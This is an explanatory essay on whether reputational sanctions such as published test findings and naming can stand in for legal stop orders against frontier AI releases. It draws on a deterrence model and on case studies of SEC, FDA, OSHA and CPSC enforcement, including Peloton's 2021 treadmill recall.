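# Reputational sanctions as substitutes for formal powers to block AI releases

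## How public blame could deter a release, and what a stop order does differently

A reputational sanction is a loss of customers, investment, staff or political goodwill that a company suffers when its conduct becomes public. Regulators of food, workplaces and securities have relied on such losses for decades, sometimes alongside legal penalties and sometimes because they had none to impose. In artificial intelligence, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, but has no power over their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. If one of these bodies finds a dangerous fault and the developer (the company that trained the model and decides on its release) still wants to release the model, the testers can argue with the developer in private, warn other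 parts of government, or publish their findings and hope that the prospect of blame changes the developer's mind.

A stop order is a legally binding instruction not to release a product, or to withdraw it. The term has long been used in American securities law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company files a statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling securities to the public. The commission could issue a stop order to keep a deficient statement from taking effect, which made the sale unlawful. *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (Gellhorn, 1973) describes the stop order as the commission's main original enforcement tool. AI developers have also received such orders, including one to withdraw Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, but many public testers of AI models cannot issue them.

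### Naming, disclosure and fines

A published finding is a test result or investigation that a public body or independent evaluator releases, with or without the company's name. Naming means publicly identifying a company or model as unsafe, or as in breach of a rule or promise. Their effects can differ greatly. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health was a published finding about a whole industry. Gellhorn reports that cigarette sales fell sharply after it, but no single firm lost ground to its rivals, and the manufacturers could oppose it together.

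In July 1971 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered that a New York man had died of botulism after eating vichyssoise made by Bon Vivant, a small family-owned soup maker. The agency announced a recall of 6,444 cans in strongly worded press releases and soon extended it to everything the firm made. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy less than a month later, though only five cans turned out to contain the toxin.

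General disclosure rules, by contrast, make every company in a class reveal the same kind of fact and leave the judgment to the reader. A law requiring developers to publish a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, would be one such rule. The legal scholar Yadin (2019), who introduced the term "regulatory shaming" for negative publicity by government agencies about companies, distinguishes shaming from disclosure by whether it involves condemnation. A food label that lists the grams of trans fat per serving does not condemn the manufacturer, but an agency that ranked manufacturers by trans fat and criticized the worst ones would be shaming them. The distinction is not always clear. When the SEC made listed companies report the ratio of their chief executive's pay to the median employee's, it described the rule as help for shareholders. Yadin counts it as shaming, although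 no law limits the ratio.

Publicity also differs from open records. Gellhorn points out that under freedom of information law, a person who wants a document has to ask for it and pay for any long search. An agency that issues a press release publicizes the information itself. A damning test result in a file that anyone could request does not harm the developer until somebody reads it.

The state sets and collects a fine, but with a reputational sanction it only supplies information, and other people's reactions determine the damage. Yadin sees this as both a strength and a danger. Companies can dismiss a fine as the price of a violation, whereas lost esteem is harder to budget for. But the agency has little control over how much harm follows once the information is public. American courts can formally impose an adverse publicity sanction, which has been in the federal sentencing guidelines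 for organisations since 1992. Thomas and Diamantis (2024) found that judges had imposed it barely a handful of times in thirty years, so nearly all the experience with governments using public blame comes from agencies acting informally.

### From a finding to a loss

Publicity harms a developer only if someone finds the fault, someone publishes it, and readers believe the report. Those readers must also include people the company depends on, and those people must then act.

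Yadin's account of the mechanism begins at the second step and shows how easily the later ones fail. The agency may choose the wrong medium or the wrong audience, such as a polluting plant's employees when environmental groups would have cared more. The right people may also hear the message and disagree with it. Employees who see nothing wrong in what their employer does will not complain, and the process ends there. For AI models, the first step, finding faults, is also hard. Testers often have only a short window before release to examine a system that its own makers do not fully understand, and those who rely on the developer's goodwill for access have a reason to keep quiet about what they find.

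Which people matter? Yadin (2022), in *How Regulatory Shaming Can Help Solve Corporate Climate Obstruction*, lists employees, shareholders and potential investors, customers, creditors, policymakers, the media and campaigning organisations, among others. For an AI developer the list comes down to roughly five groups:

- customers, above all businesses that build the model into their own products and would share the blame for an accident;
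- investors, who can sell their shares or decline to fund the next model;
- staff, who can protest or leave for a competitor;
- insurers, absent from Yadin's list, who can raise the price of liability cover or refuse it;
- governments, which can cancel contracts, open inquiries or start drafting laws.

How strongly these groups react to a warning depends on the product. Gellhorn compared warnings about food with warnings about cars and found that the reaction did not track the danger. Food warnings emptied shelves, while notices of car defects had little effect, although the defects were usually more serious and more likely to cause harm. Gellhorn suggested several reasons. Drivers may have concluded that unsafe cars are inevitable. The car industry was less competitive, so buyers had fewer alternatives. Cars cost far more than food, last for years and attract brand loyalty. The road safety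 agency also issued notices constantly, giving trivial and grave defects much the same prominence, until they stopped being news. It is unclear whether frontier models are more like food or cars in this respect. Few firms make them, as with cars, and a business that has built its software around one will be slow to switch, but an individual subscriber can switch in minutes.

Some evidence on the size of the loss comes from a 1993 study by Karpoff and Lott, cited by Yadin. It found that a company's share price fell by an average of up to 5 per cent when the press first reported alleged fraud or similar crimes, which is a lot of money for a large firm. But fraud usually cheats people who deal with the company, which gives them a reason to leave. If a model's main danger is that it would help a stranger attack other strangers, its paying customers may be content with it, and the 5 per cent figure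 is a poor guide to the developer's loss.

In *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, Fisse and Braithwaite (1983) concluded that adverse publicity is a valuable means of controlling corporations, even when it leads to no conviction and no financial loss. They drew mainly on interviews at 17 transnational corporations that had been through publicity crises over allegations of harmful conduct, and only a few of the cases involved a financial impact. If they are right, a calculation in dollars understates what managers stand to lose. But because every company in the sample had already been through a crisis, the interviews cannot show how often damaging allegations go unnoticed.

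### The developer's sum

The economic theory of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, holds that an expected penalty is its probability multiplied by its size. Applied to a release, it gives a simple condition. A developer that cares only about money holds a model back if

p × (R + F) > G

where G is the gain from releasing now instead of waiting, p is the chance that the fault comes to light and people believe it, R is the reputational loss if that happens, and F is any fine that follows. The first three steps of the chain sit inside p. The last two, whether the right people notice and what they do about it, determine R.

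In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to gain $400 million by releasing this month, because a rival will launch soon. Testers have an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault, a 75 per cent chance of publishing it if they find it, and a 50 per cent chance of convincing readers if they publish. The probability of exposure, p, is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3. Exposure would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business (R), and there is no fine. The expected loss is 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million, which is less than the $400 million gain, so releasing is still profitable. If R stays the same, the developer breaks even at p = 0.4 and is deterred only if p is higher.

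The table varies the same invented case. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and G is 400 throughout.

| Change to the case | p | R | F | Expected loss | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | Releases |
| Testers publish every fault they find | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | Indifferent |
| They also convince readers 60% of the time | 0.48 | 1,000 | 0 | 480 | Holds back |
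| As in the row above, but half the lost business stays | 0.48 | 500 | 0 | 240 | Releases |
| Original case with a fine | 0.30 | 1,000 | 400 | 420 | Holds back |

A testing body can raise p by hiring better testers, committing in advance to publishing, and building a record of being right. It has much less influence over R, and none over G, which rises with competition. The condition also makes fines look more effective than they are, because it assumes that a fine follows whenever the public believes the finding, whereas a real regulator would have to prove a breach.

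If the fault also carries an expected harm of $1 billion to people outside the deal, another invented figure, the developer still expects to come out $100 million ahead. But even if the whole $400 million counts as a benefit to society, the release leaves society as a whole $600 million worse off. For the developer to make the right choice whatever the value of G, the expected penalty would have to equal the expected harm. Yadin, following the economic literature, defines perfect deterrence this way. At p = 0.3 and with no fine, R would have to be about $3.3 billion.

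Nothing makes R equal that number. R depends on what audiences feel and what alternatives they have, and it can be too low or too high. It was too low for the car notices. It was too high in the cranberry scare of 1959, which Gellhorn reconstructs from FDA files. On 9 November, shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary told a news conference that berries from Washington and Oregon might carry a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats, and would not vouch for berries from other states. Almost the whole national crop went unsold. The government later cleared 99 per cent of it. According to the scientist who ran the rat experiments, a person would have had to eat 15,000 pounds of contaminated cranberries a day for years to be harmed. Congress eventually paid the growers about $9 million.

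Public blame is also limited as a deterrent because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a model could do damage many times greater than its developer's total value, the threat of blame would not make the developer account for most of that harm, even if exposure and ruin were certain.

### Pricing a release and preventing one

Under the threat of public blame, a developer can still release an unsafe model if it is willing to accept the damage to its reputation. A stop order prohibits the release. A company could defy the order and take the punishment, but detection is almost certain because a public release is visible the same day, whereas a hidden fault may never come to light. The regulator also no longer has to persuade customers of anything. A large gain from the release therefore makes much less difference to the company's decision.

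Three of a stop order's requirements are demanding. The authority has to know about the fault in time, a statute has to give it the power to issue the order, and the developer has to be within its reach. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the authority has to know before release, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* (Packin and Jabotinsky, 2024) describes a case from cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of funds, making it illegal for Americans to use. The service was self-executing code with no operator who could switch it off, and by one report it processed more than $2 million the next day.

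Publicity also depends on detecting problems in time, though less than a stop order does. A finding published a month after release can still hurt the developer, and the memory of it may influence the next release, but it doesn't help people the first release has already harmed.

Public blame and stop orders can both target a safe product by mistake. If a regulator wrongly blocks a model, the developer loses some or all of G, and users go without something useful. But a stop order usually comes with procedural safeguards. Under American law, Gellhorn notes, an agency ordinarily has to give notice and a chance of a hearing before it issues a formal order, and it often has to give reasons. It can issue a press release without doing any of this, and no court can undo the effects. In October 1971, the FDA warned the country that a brand of canned green beans might contain botulinum toxin, after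 a boy who had eaten them tested positive. Antibiotics he had taken for a cold had caused the result, and the agency withdrew the warning within days. The manufacturer put its losses in the millions of dollars.

An authority can lift a mistaken order, and the product can go back on sale. Italy banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return a few weeks later. No authority can restore a lost reputation on a given date. But hearings take time, and the FDA's commissioner defended the green bean warning on the ground that, with botulism, the agency sometimes has to act before the science is complete.

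### With legal power behind it, or without

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the most influential account of how soft and hard measures fit together, the enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, which is broad because most cases should be resolved there. The higher levels, in order of severity, are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if a company keeps breaking the rules, and moves back down when it complies.

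Mild measures at the base of an enforcement pyramid work because there are harsher ones above them. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, observes that taxpayers generally comply with persuasion and education, and that they know the authority has coercive power and can use it. An earlier article by the same author, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls the ideal agency the "Benign Big Gun", which can speak softly because it carries big sticks and a graded set of smaller ones. A 2020 book review on the blog Regulatory Frontlines adds that the agency must also be willing to use the severest measure. Intermediate sanctions matter too, because a regulator that can only warn a company or destroy it will mostly warn, and companies know this.

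Yadin would add shaming to the pyramid as another, fairly soft level. Publicity then supplements legal power. It can make a small fine a stronger deterrent, or let the regulator inspect less often for the same deterrent effect. The SEC once used publicity this way. It published full findings with some of its stop orders, even when the company had admitted the deficiencies and accepted the order, so that the order prevented the sale and the findings warned everyone else. Matthew Johnson found that press releases about workplace safety violations reduced injuries at other workplaces. This is some of the best evidence for publicity, and it also comes from an agency that can impose penalties.

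In its 1973 recommendation *Adverse Agency Publicity*, the Administrative Conference of the United States noted that some agencies used publicity as their primary method of enforcement, while for others it was incidental to formal sanctions. An agency of the first kind uses publicity as a substitute for formal sanctions, so it has only the lower part of the enforcement pyramid and lacks the stronger measures above it.

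Yadin thinks shaming can often be enough without formal powers behind it, particularly for new technologies, where regulators may lack powers because legislators have not caught up. Yadin's article, *Regulatory Shaming*, argues that shaming is quicker, simpler and cheaper than other enforcement. It also lets the regulator test an industry. If companies respond to criticism, a binding law may be unnecessary, and if they do not, the case for one becomes much easier to make. On this view, the prospect of legislation substitutes for the stronger sanctions the regulator lacks. That is plausible where a legislature is able and inclined to act, but the threat has little force if companies expect deadlock.

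The most striking success for a substitute in Gellhorn's survey supports this. In August 1971 President Nixon froze American wages and prices. The freeze did not cover dividends, and the Cost of Living Council, which ran it, had no legal authority over them, but the President asked companies not to raise them. When six large firms seemed to have done so, the council summoned their chief executives to Washington by telegram, and its acting chairman read the text aloud at a televised news conference. The executives heard in advance that they would have no practical chance to reply. Five firms gave way at the meeting and the sixth followed within days. Another 1,250 large corporations received a telegram asking them to confirm their cooperation, and no further dividend increases occurred during the period. However, the council had misread the announcements of two of the six firms, which had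 not declared an increase.

This worked very well as deterrence, but the conditions were unusual. The President backed it during a national emergency, the conduct was easy to observe, and the companies gave up little by complying. The President also had a formal power in reserve. Gellhorn notes in a footnote that Congress had authorised him to control dividends and that he had chosen not to.

The FDA had intermediate powers in the same period. It could not order a recall, but it could ask a court for a seizure or an injunction. Both were slow and expensive, so it asked companies to recall products voluntarily and threatened publicity if they refused. Gellhorn judged that this threat was usually the agency's most effective means of persuasion. It led to about 1,400 recalls in the 1970 fiscal year. Companies took the threat seriously because the whole food industry had seen in the cranberry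 disaster how large R could be.

Gellhorn nevertheless concluded that publicity should usually be a sanction of last resort. It lets an agency get around limits that the legislature meant to impose, and companies that give in to the threat never test in court whether the agency's demand was lawful. Nearly forty years later, *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (Cortez, 2011) found that most agencies still had no standards for what they published. Markets had also become much faster, and share prices could drop sharply on news of a preliminary investigation that had not yet uncovered any wrongdoing. Cortez reviewed more than two dozen court challenges and found judges very reluctant to hear them, mostly because they did not regard a press release as a final decision open to review. Cortez proposed that courts review publicity that an agency uses as a punishment,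 and that Congress give agencies stronger legal powers where necessary, so that they do not have to punish by press release.

The pyramid helps least with catastrophic risk. Yadin notes that responsive regulation suits agencies and companies that deal with each other often, but does not suit possible catastrophes. Frontier developers do deal with testers often, since they release models repeatedly and a tester can respond to each one in light of the last. But the method depends on starting gently and escalating after a violation, and if the first violation is the release of a model that causes a disaster, escalation comes too late.

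## Press releases on workplace safety violations in the United States

Matthew Johnson studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American factories, building sites and other workplaces. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, which covered less than 1 per cent of the 8 million workplaces they regulate. The average inspection between 2009 and 2012 led to only about $4,600 in penalties, so a manager who worried just about fines had little reason to spend money on safety.

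In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. David Michaels, who headed OSHA until 2017, called this policy "regulation by shaming". Two regions, New England and the Southeast, had already used such a rule for years, while some others had issued almost no releases. Each release named the company and described the violations, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and the trade press. In April 2009, under the older regional rule, OSHA issued a release about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, with $73,275 in penalties. The release suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

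Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure what this publicity did to safety at other workplaces.

### Why the cutoff isolates publicity

OSHA publicised the worst offenders, and only about 1 per cent of inspections reached the cutoff, so comparing publicised companies with all the others would mislead. Companies close to the cutoff, however, are much alike. For example, two plants in the same industry might receive penalties of $39,000 and $41,000. Both have been inspected and their hazards are probably similar, but the second is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. If the workplaces around the second plant then become safer than those around the first, publicity is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison of cases just above and just below a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

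The comparison is invalid if companies or inspectors can choose which side of the cutoff a plant falls on. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gives reasons to think they did not. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so companies did not know what figure to negotiate down to. Inspectors could in principle have moved a penalty across it, but officials said that the penalty formula was mechanical, and penalties did not bunch on either side. Plants just above and just below the cutoff also had similar records of past inspections and violations. When Johnson repeated the analysis with false cutoffs at other amounts, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, a penalty above $40,000 affected neighbouring workplaces only in the two regions that already had the rule.

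Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted the result. He objected in *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020), an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. Many things do affect safety, but they could produce this result only if they changed abruptly at $40,000, and only in the places and years where OSHA used that figure.

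### How much other workplaces improved

The main result covers workplaces in the same industry as the penalised site and within 5 km (about three miles) of it, over the next three years. Johnson's *Online Appendix* gives the underlying figures. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near sites just above the cutoff than near sites just below it. This understates the effect of a press release, because OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely. Some inspectors sent in the details too late for a release, and some offices publicised smaller penalties when a hazard was new. Crossing the cutoff therefore raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. If the whole difference came from those extra releases, each one prevented 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per inspection, a 73 per cent fall from the average of 2.3 near sites below the cutoff.

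That figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.64 violations, so the data are also compatible with a true fall of only about a fifth. The data omit violations at workplaces that OSHA did not inspect. If publicity prevented accidents at the most dangerous sites, inspectors would visit fewer of them, and the sites they did inspect would look safer than workplaces overall. The draft therefore repeats the comparison using only inspections that OSHA planned in advance, and finds almost the same difference.

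The effect shrank with distance, from about 37 per cent for all workplaces within 10 km to 30 per cent within 50 km. Workplaces in other industries did not improve at any distance. Within the industry, both minor and serious violations fell, including those that inspectors classed as wilful or repeated, and the improvement lasted for the full three years.

Injuries also fell, as measured in the draft by inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Over three years, groups of workplaces near a site just above the cutoff had 47 per cent fewer such inspections than groups near a site just below it. These accidents are rare, so the percentage is based on small numbers. The evidence on the named companies themselves is weaker. They had fewer violations at later inspections, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant once Johnson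 excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

### Where the figure of 210 inspections comes from

Johnson's most quoted result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve what a single press release does. As Johnson explained to Safety+Health, the calculation has three inputs. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 km. Those inspections find about 30 per cent fewer violations than they otherwise would. And according to a 2010 study, an ordinary inspection reduces violations at the next inspection of the same site by 48 per cent. The equivalent number of inspections is therefore

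311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194

which is close to 210, and rounding in the inputs probably explains the gap.

The figure of 210 depends heavily on the inputs. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 km and arrived at "at least 40". The 2010 study gave a range of 28 to 48 per cent for the effect of an inspection, and using the low end would raise the figure to more than 330. The calculation also includes a press release's effect on the whole neighbourhood but an inspection's effect only on the inspected site. If news of inspections travels among managers even without a press release, 210 is too high. Each press release also required an inspection first, so OSHA could not have replaced inspections with press releases.

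### Unions and local newspapers

The average combines very different effects. The table gives the estimated effect of one press release on violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same industry. The union rows cover workplaces within 10 km, and the newspaper rows cover those between 5 and 50 km away.

| Area around the named site | Change in violations per inspection | Average number of violations |
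|---|---|---|
| Counties with more unionised workplaces | −1.77 | 2.37 |
| Counties with fewer unionised workplaces | 0.00 | 2.18 |
| States without "right-to-work" laws | −1.69 | 2.47 |
| States with "right-to-work" laws | +0.16 | 1.86 |
| Leading newspaper serves few postcodes | −1.29 | 2.58 |
| Leading newspaper serves many postcodes | −0.42 | 2.05 |

Right-to-work laws weaken unions by letting employees decline to pay dues to a union that negotiates for them. Press releases had no detectable effect where unions were weak, by either measure. Johnson concluded that employers mainly feared their own workers, who might read about a nearby plant and then demand safer conditions, ask for higher pay or leave. In strongly unionised areas, even workplaces without a union improved, perhaps because their managers wanted to keep one out. States with right-to-work laws differ from the rest in other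 ways, including generally more business-friendly policies, so union strength may not fully explain the difference.

Small newspapers were more likely than large ones to cover a press release, and the effect was larger where a small paper dominated. Johnson (2022), in slides also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, described this as a larger effect in areas with robust local newspapers. Later work by Jonas Heese and co-authors, which Johnson discussed in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, supports this by finding that companies broke more rules after a local newspaper in their area closed. The American Economic Association, in *Regulation by shaming* (2020), noted that the decline of unions and local papers could make press releases less effective.

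The press releases may also have influenced people other than workers. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA issued a release about the supplier, and company lawyers told Michaels that their clients feared a press release more than a fine. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Fisse and Braithwaite's interviews, in which managers worried about more than money.

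### What the inspectors contributed

OSHA had inspected and penalised the companies on both sides of the cutoff, so the comparison measures the effect of adding publicity to legal enforcement, not the effect of publicity alone.

Some of the effect may also have come from OSHA's use of its legal powers. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses records of more than a million tips from workers to OSHA, and the same kind of cutoff, to study 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023. After a release, tips about workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15 per cent. The rise was concentrated in states with strong unions, and there was no significant increase when news outlets ignored the release. The additional tips led to about 172 more inspections and 845 more violations found in the six months after the releases. Injury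 rates fell over the following two years.

Workers who heard the news could call an inspector. This made their anger more damaging to the employer, and a testing body without enforcement powers cannot offer workers that option. But the increase in tips faded after about six months, while compliance stayed higher for three years, so tips cannot account for all of the improvement. Johnson also found that, at other workplaces, violations described in a press release fell no faster than violations it did not mention. If managers had simply been learning what inspectors were looking for, the violations in the release should have fallen more.

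### From workplaces to AI models

The most obvious difference between the UK AI Security Institute and OSHA is that the Institute lacks legal backing, but the conduct they deal with differs too. OSHA covers thousands of workplaces, where faults such as a missing guardrail are common, visible to an inspector and often cheap to fix. A developer that holds back a frontier model can lose a large part of a year's advantage over its rivals, so in the deterrence inequality the gain from releasing is much bigger relative to the loss of reputation. The aims also differ. A 73 per cent fall in routine violations is a very good result for a safety agency, but the same proportional fall in the chance of a catastrophic release would leave more than a quarter of the danger.

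OSHA's press releases were effective because of pressure from workers, who were themselves at risk of injury. Researchers at an AI developer have scarce skills, which may give them as much bargaining power as a union would, but a model's dangers fall mostly on other people, so the researchers would have to act out of concern for strangers. Some surely would, but the OSHA evidence doesn't show how many.

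Other features of the AI industry favour publicity as a sanction. OSHA's press releases influenced companies that read the same trade press as the company named. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, and news about them does not depend on local newspapers, so a public finding about one developer would reach the others within hours.

A publicity policy is easy to abandon, however. Safety+Health reports that the first Trump administration ended OSHA's cutoff rule for press releases, and Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter that releases fell from a few dozen a month to four or five. OSHA could still inspect workplaces and fine employers, but an AI tester that relied on publicity alone would have no other sanction if its policy were dropped.

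### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Workers can punish an unsafe employer because they sell it their labour. Studies of share prices suggest that this kind of business relationship matters for other misconduct too. These "event studies" compare a company's share price in the days around an announcement of wrongdoing with the price that the movement of the whole market would predict. The unexplained part of any fall is what investors expect the news to cost the company. Researchers subtract fines and compensation from this amount and treat the remainder as the reputational loss.

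In most countries, news of an investigation leaks out over months, which makes the reputational damage harder to measure. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, largely avoided this problem by studying Britain, where the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing in public until they had established misconduct and set the penalty. They started with 341 announcements from 2001 to 2011, kept those about listed companies or their subsidiaries, and then removed cases with leaks, unclear compensation or other news at the same time, which left 40.

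Over three days, share prices in these cases fell by an average of 1.68 per cent more than the market predicted. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the size of the fines, and it was unrelated to how large the fine was. But the average combined two very different groups:

- In 26 cases the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products or publishing important news late. Its shares fell by 2.62 per cent.
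- In 14 cases the harm fell on outsiders. The company had, for instance, neglected controls against money laundering or failed to report transactions properly. Its shares rose by 0.24 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

With only fourteen cases, the reported statistics suggest that the data are still compatible with a true loss of about 2 per cent in the second group. Half of those cases were failures to report transactions, which investors may have seen as paperwork. They might have reacted more strongly to serious harm.

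Pollution is a better test in that respect, because it can gravely harm outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies lost market value when news of their violations broke, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so reputation added little. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty data for 148. Shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent on first reports of an allegation. Reputational damage made up an estimated one-fifth or so of the loss in share value, too little to distinguish from zero. Earlier work on fraud had put reputation at more than 90 per cent of the total penalty. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the pollution study, confirmed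 its result and again found no significant reputational loss in more recent data.

The usual explanation is that cheated customers have a reason to leave, but customers who learn that their bank was careless about money laundering still get the same service at the same price.

An AI developer can harm both customers and outsiders. If its coding agent deletes a client's files or its chatbot leaks private conversations, the victims are customers, and public blame should be expensive. But governments test frontier models largely because of dangers to outsiders, such as help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and these studies suggest that reputational sanctions are weakest in those cases. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that legal penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders, but a body that can only publish cannot impose such penalties.

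A large enough disaster may be an exception. Research that Johnson cites found that BP's sales volumes and margins fell significantly in the weeks after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. Most of the motorists who went elsewhere had not been harmed by the spill. But a tester needs customers to react to a warning, not to a disaster that has already happened.

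## The 2021 Peloton treadmill warning and the limits of naming products

On 17 April 2021 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) urged families with children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. Peloton called the warning misleading and refused to recall the machine. Eighteen days after the warning, it issued a recall and its chief executive apologised. The agency had no quick and certain way to force a recall, and relied on the warning instead.

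### From the first reports to the recall

Peloton sold about 125,000 Tread+ machines in the United States from September 2018, for about $4,295 each. The treadmill could pull adults, children, pets and loose objects under its rear end. According to the charges in CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), Peloton began receiving reports of such accidents in December 2018. It started moving a warning label to the rear of the machine and looked into adding a guard, but it did not tell the agency, although the law requires companies to report a possible serious hazard immediately. On 3 March 2021 Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died, and it reported to the agency the next day. By then there had been more than 150 reports, including the death and 13 injuries. Peloton later settled the case without admitting the charges.

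The CPSC then had to subpoena customer contact details that Peloton had left out. Gizmodo Australia, relaying a Washington Post story, reported that Peloton was also negotiating the wording and timing of a public alert. On Saturday 17 April the agency issued the warning without Peloton's agreement, citing 39 incidents and releasing a video of the hazard. At least one accident seemed to have happened while a parent was running, so locking the machine when it was idle would not be enough.

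Most of the facts in the warning were already public. Peloton itself had announced the child's death in March, and other incidents were also known, according to Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021). The warning added an official judgement that parents should stop using the product, which made it shaming in Yadin's sense.

Peloton's shares fell the following Monday. *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up* (Wahba, 2021) reported a drop of 10 per cent, and BNN Bloomberg's *Peloton slumps after U.S. agency warns on treadmill risks* reported one of just over 8 per cent at another point in the day. Bank of America lowered its target price for the stock, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called for a recall. John Foley, the chief executive, told customers that Peloton had "no intention" of recalling the treadmill.

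On 5 May Peloton and the agency jointly announced the recall. CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021) lists 72 reports besides the death, including 29 of injuries to children. This count is well above the 39 incidents in the April warning but less than half the total in the later settlement, so the public seems to have judged the machine on incomplete figures. Owners could return the treadmill for a full refund, or keep it and have Peloton move it to a room that children and pets could not enter.

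### What defiance and compliance cost

Wahba (2021) reported in *Peloton shares tank after it decides to recall treadmills* that the shares closed 15 per cent down on the day of the recall. That is a larger fall than either figure for the Monday after the warning, so it is hard to argue that the share price alone forced Peloton to give in. The comparison is rough because neither fall is adjusted for the wider market, and because on 5 May Peloton also recalled a second treadmill, whose screen could come loose and drop.

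The next day Peloton said that the recall would cut sales in the current quarter by about $165 million, to $915 million. *Peloton reveals the cost of its treadmill recall* (Gurman, 2021) reports that the company's shares rose about 4 per cent in late trading because investors had expected worse. Much of the $165 million is probably the direct cost of stopping sales and giving refunds, so the figure is not a measure of the damage to Peloton's reputation.

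The fine came in January 2023 and was much smaller, at $19,065,000. Of this, $16,025,000 was for reporting late and $3,040,000 for delivering 38 treadmills after the recall. CPSC (2023) noted that the total could exceed the legal maximum for one violation only because Peloton had committed two.

In the deterrence inequality, Peloton's gain from holding out was small. It earned about 90 per cent of its revenue from bikes, so by defending the treadmill it risked the reputation of its main business to protect a sideline. Bank of America was concerned about subscriber growth across the company. A frontier model, by contrast, is usually its developer's main product.

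### The legal route to a recall, and section 6(b)

Under section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, the CPSC can order a company to stop distributing a product and to repair it, replace it or refund buyers, although news reports often say that the agency cannot order a recall. In most cases it must first offer a formal hearing, which resembles a trial. While the hearing is pending, it can ask a federal court for an injunction against further sales. It can also sue on the ground that a product is "imminently hazardous". Once it has filed that suit, it can issue an order without the hearing, but it must withdraw the order if the court disagrees.

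All of these routes require the agency to litigate against a company that can afford to fight. Teresa Murray of the consumer group U.S. PIRG told Kiowa County Press (*Arizona consumer watchdogs warn of increasing product recalls*) that forcing a recall through the courts "takes years". Most recalls are therefore voluntary, but once a company agrees to one with the agency, selling the product becomes illegal. Peloton paid $3 million for breaking this ban with 38 treadmills. A warning alone does not trigger the ban, so a company can ignore it and keep selling unless the product also breaks a safety rule.

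The agency is also restricted in what it can say. Section 6(b) of the same Act, in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, applies whenever the public could readily tell from a statement which manufacturer it concerns. The procedure has several steps:

- The agency sends the company a summary at least 15 days before publication and gives it a chance to comment.
- It takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances.
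- If the company disputes a document's accuracy and the agency still wants to release it, the company gets at least five more days' notice and can ask a court to block publication.
- If the company asks, the agency prints its comments alongside the disclosure, which is why Peloton's rebuttal appeared in the warning against Peloton.

A stricter rule covers hazards that companies report themselves, as Peloton did on 4 March. The agency must keep such a report confidential unless the company consents, the agency has filed a complaint or accepted a settlement, or the agency publishes a finding that public safety requires faster disclosure, as it did for the Tread+. The agency can also skip the notice period if it has reasonable cause to believe that a product violates a safety rule.

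Robert Adler, then the agency's acting chairman, called section 6(b) a "gag order". His *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler* (2021) says that the agency often had to negotiate for weeks before it could issue any warning, and that no other federal health and safety agency faced the same restriction. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Submits Comments to U.S. CPSC on Section 6b* (2023) says that disclosure often takes many years, while people continue to use the product.

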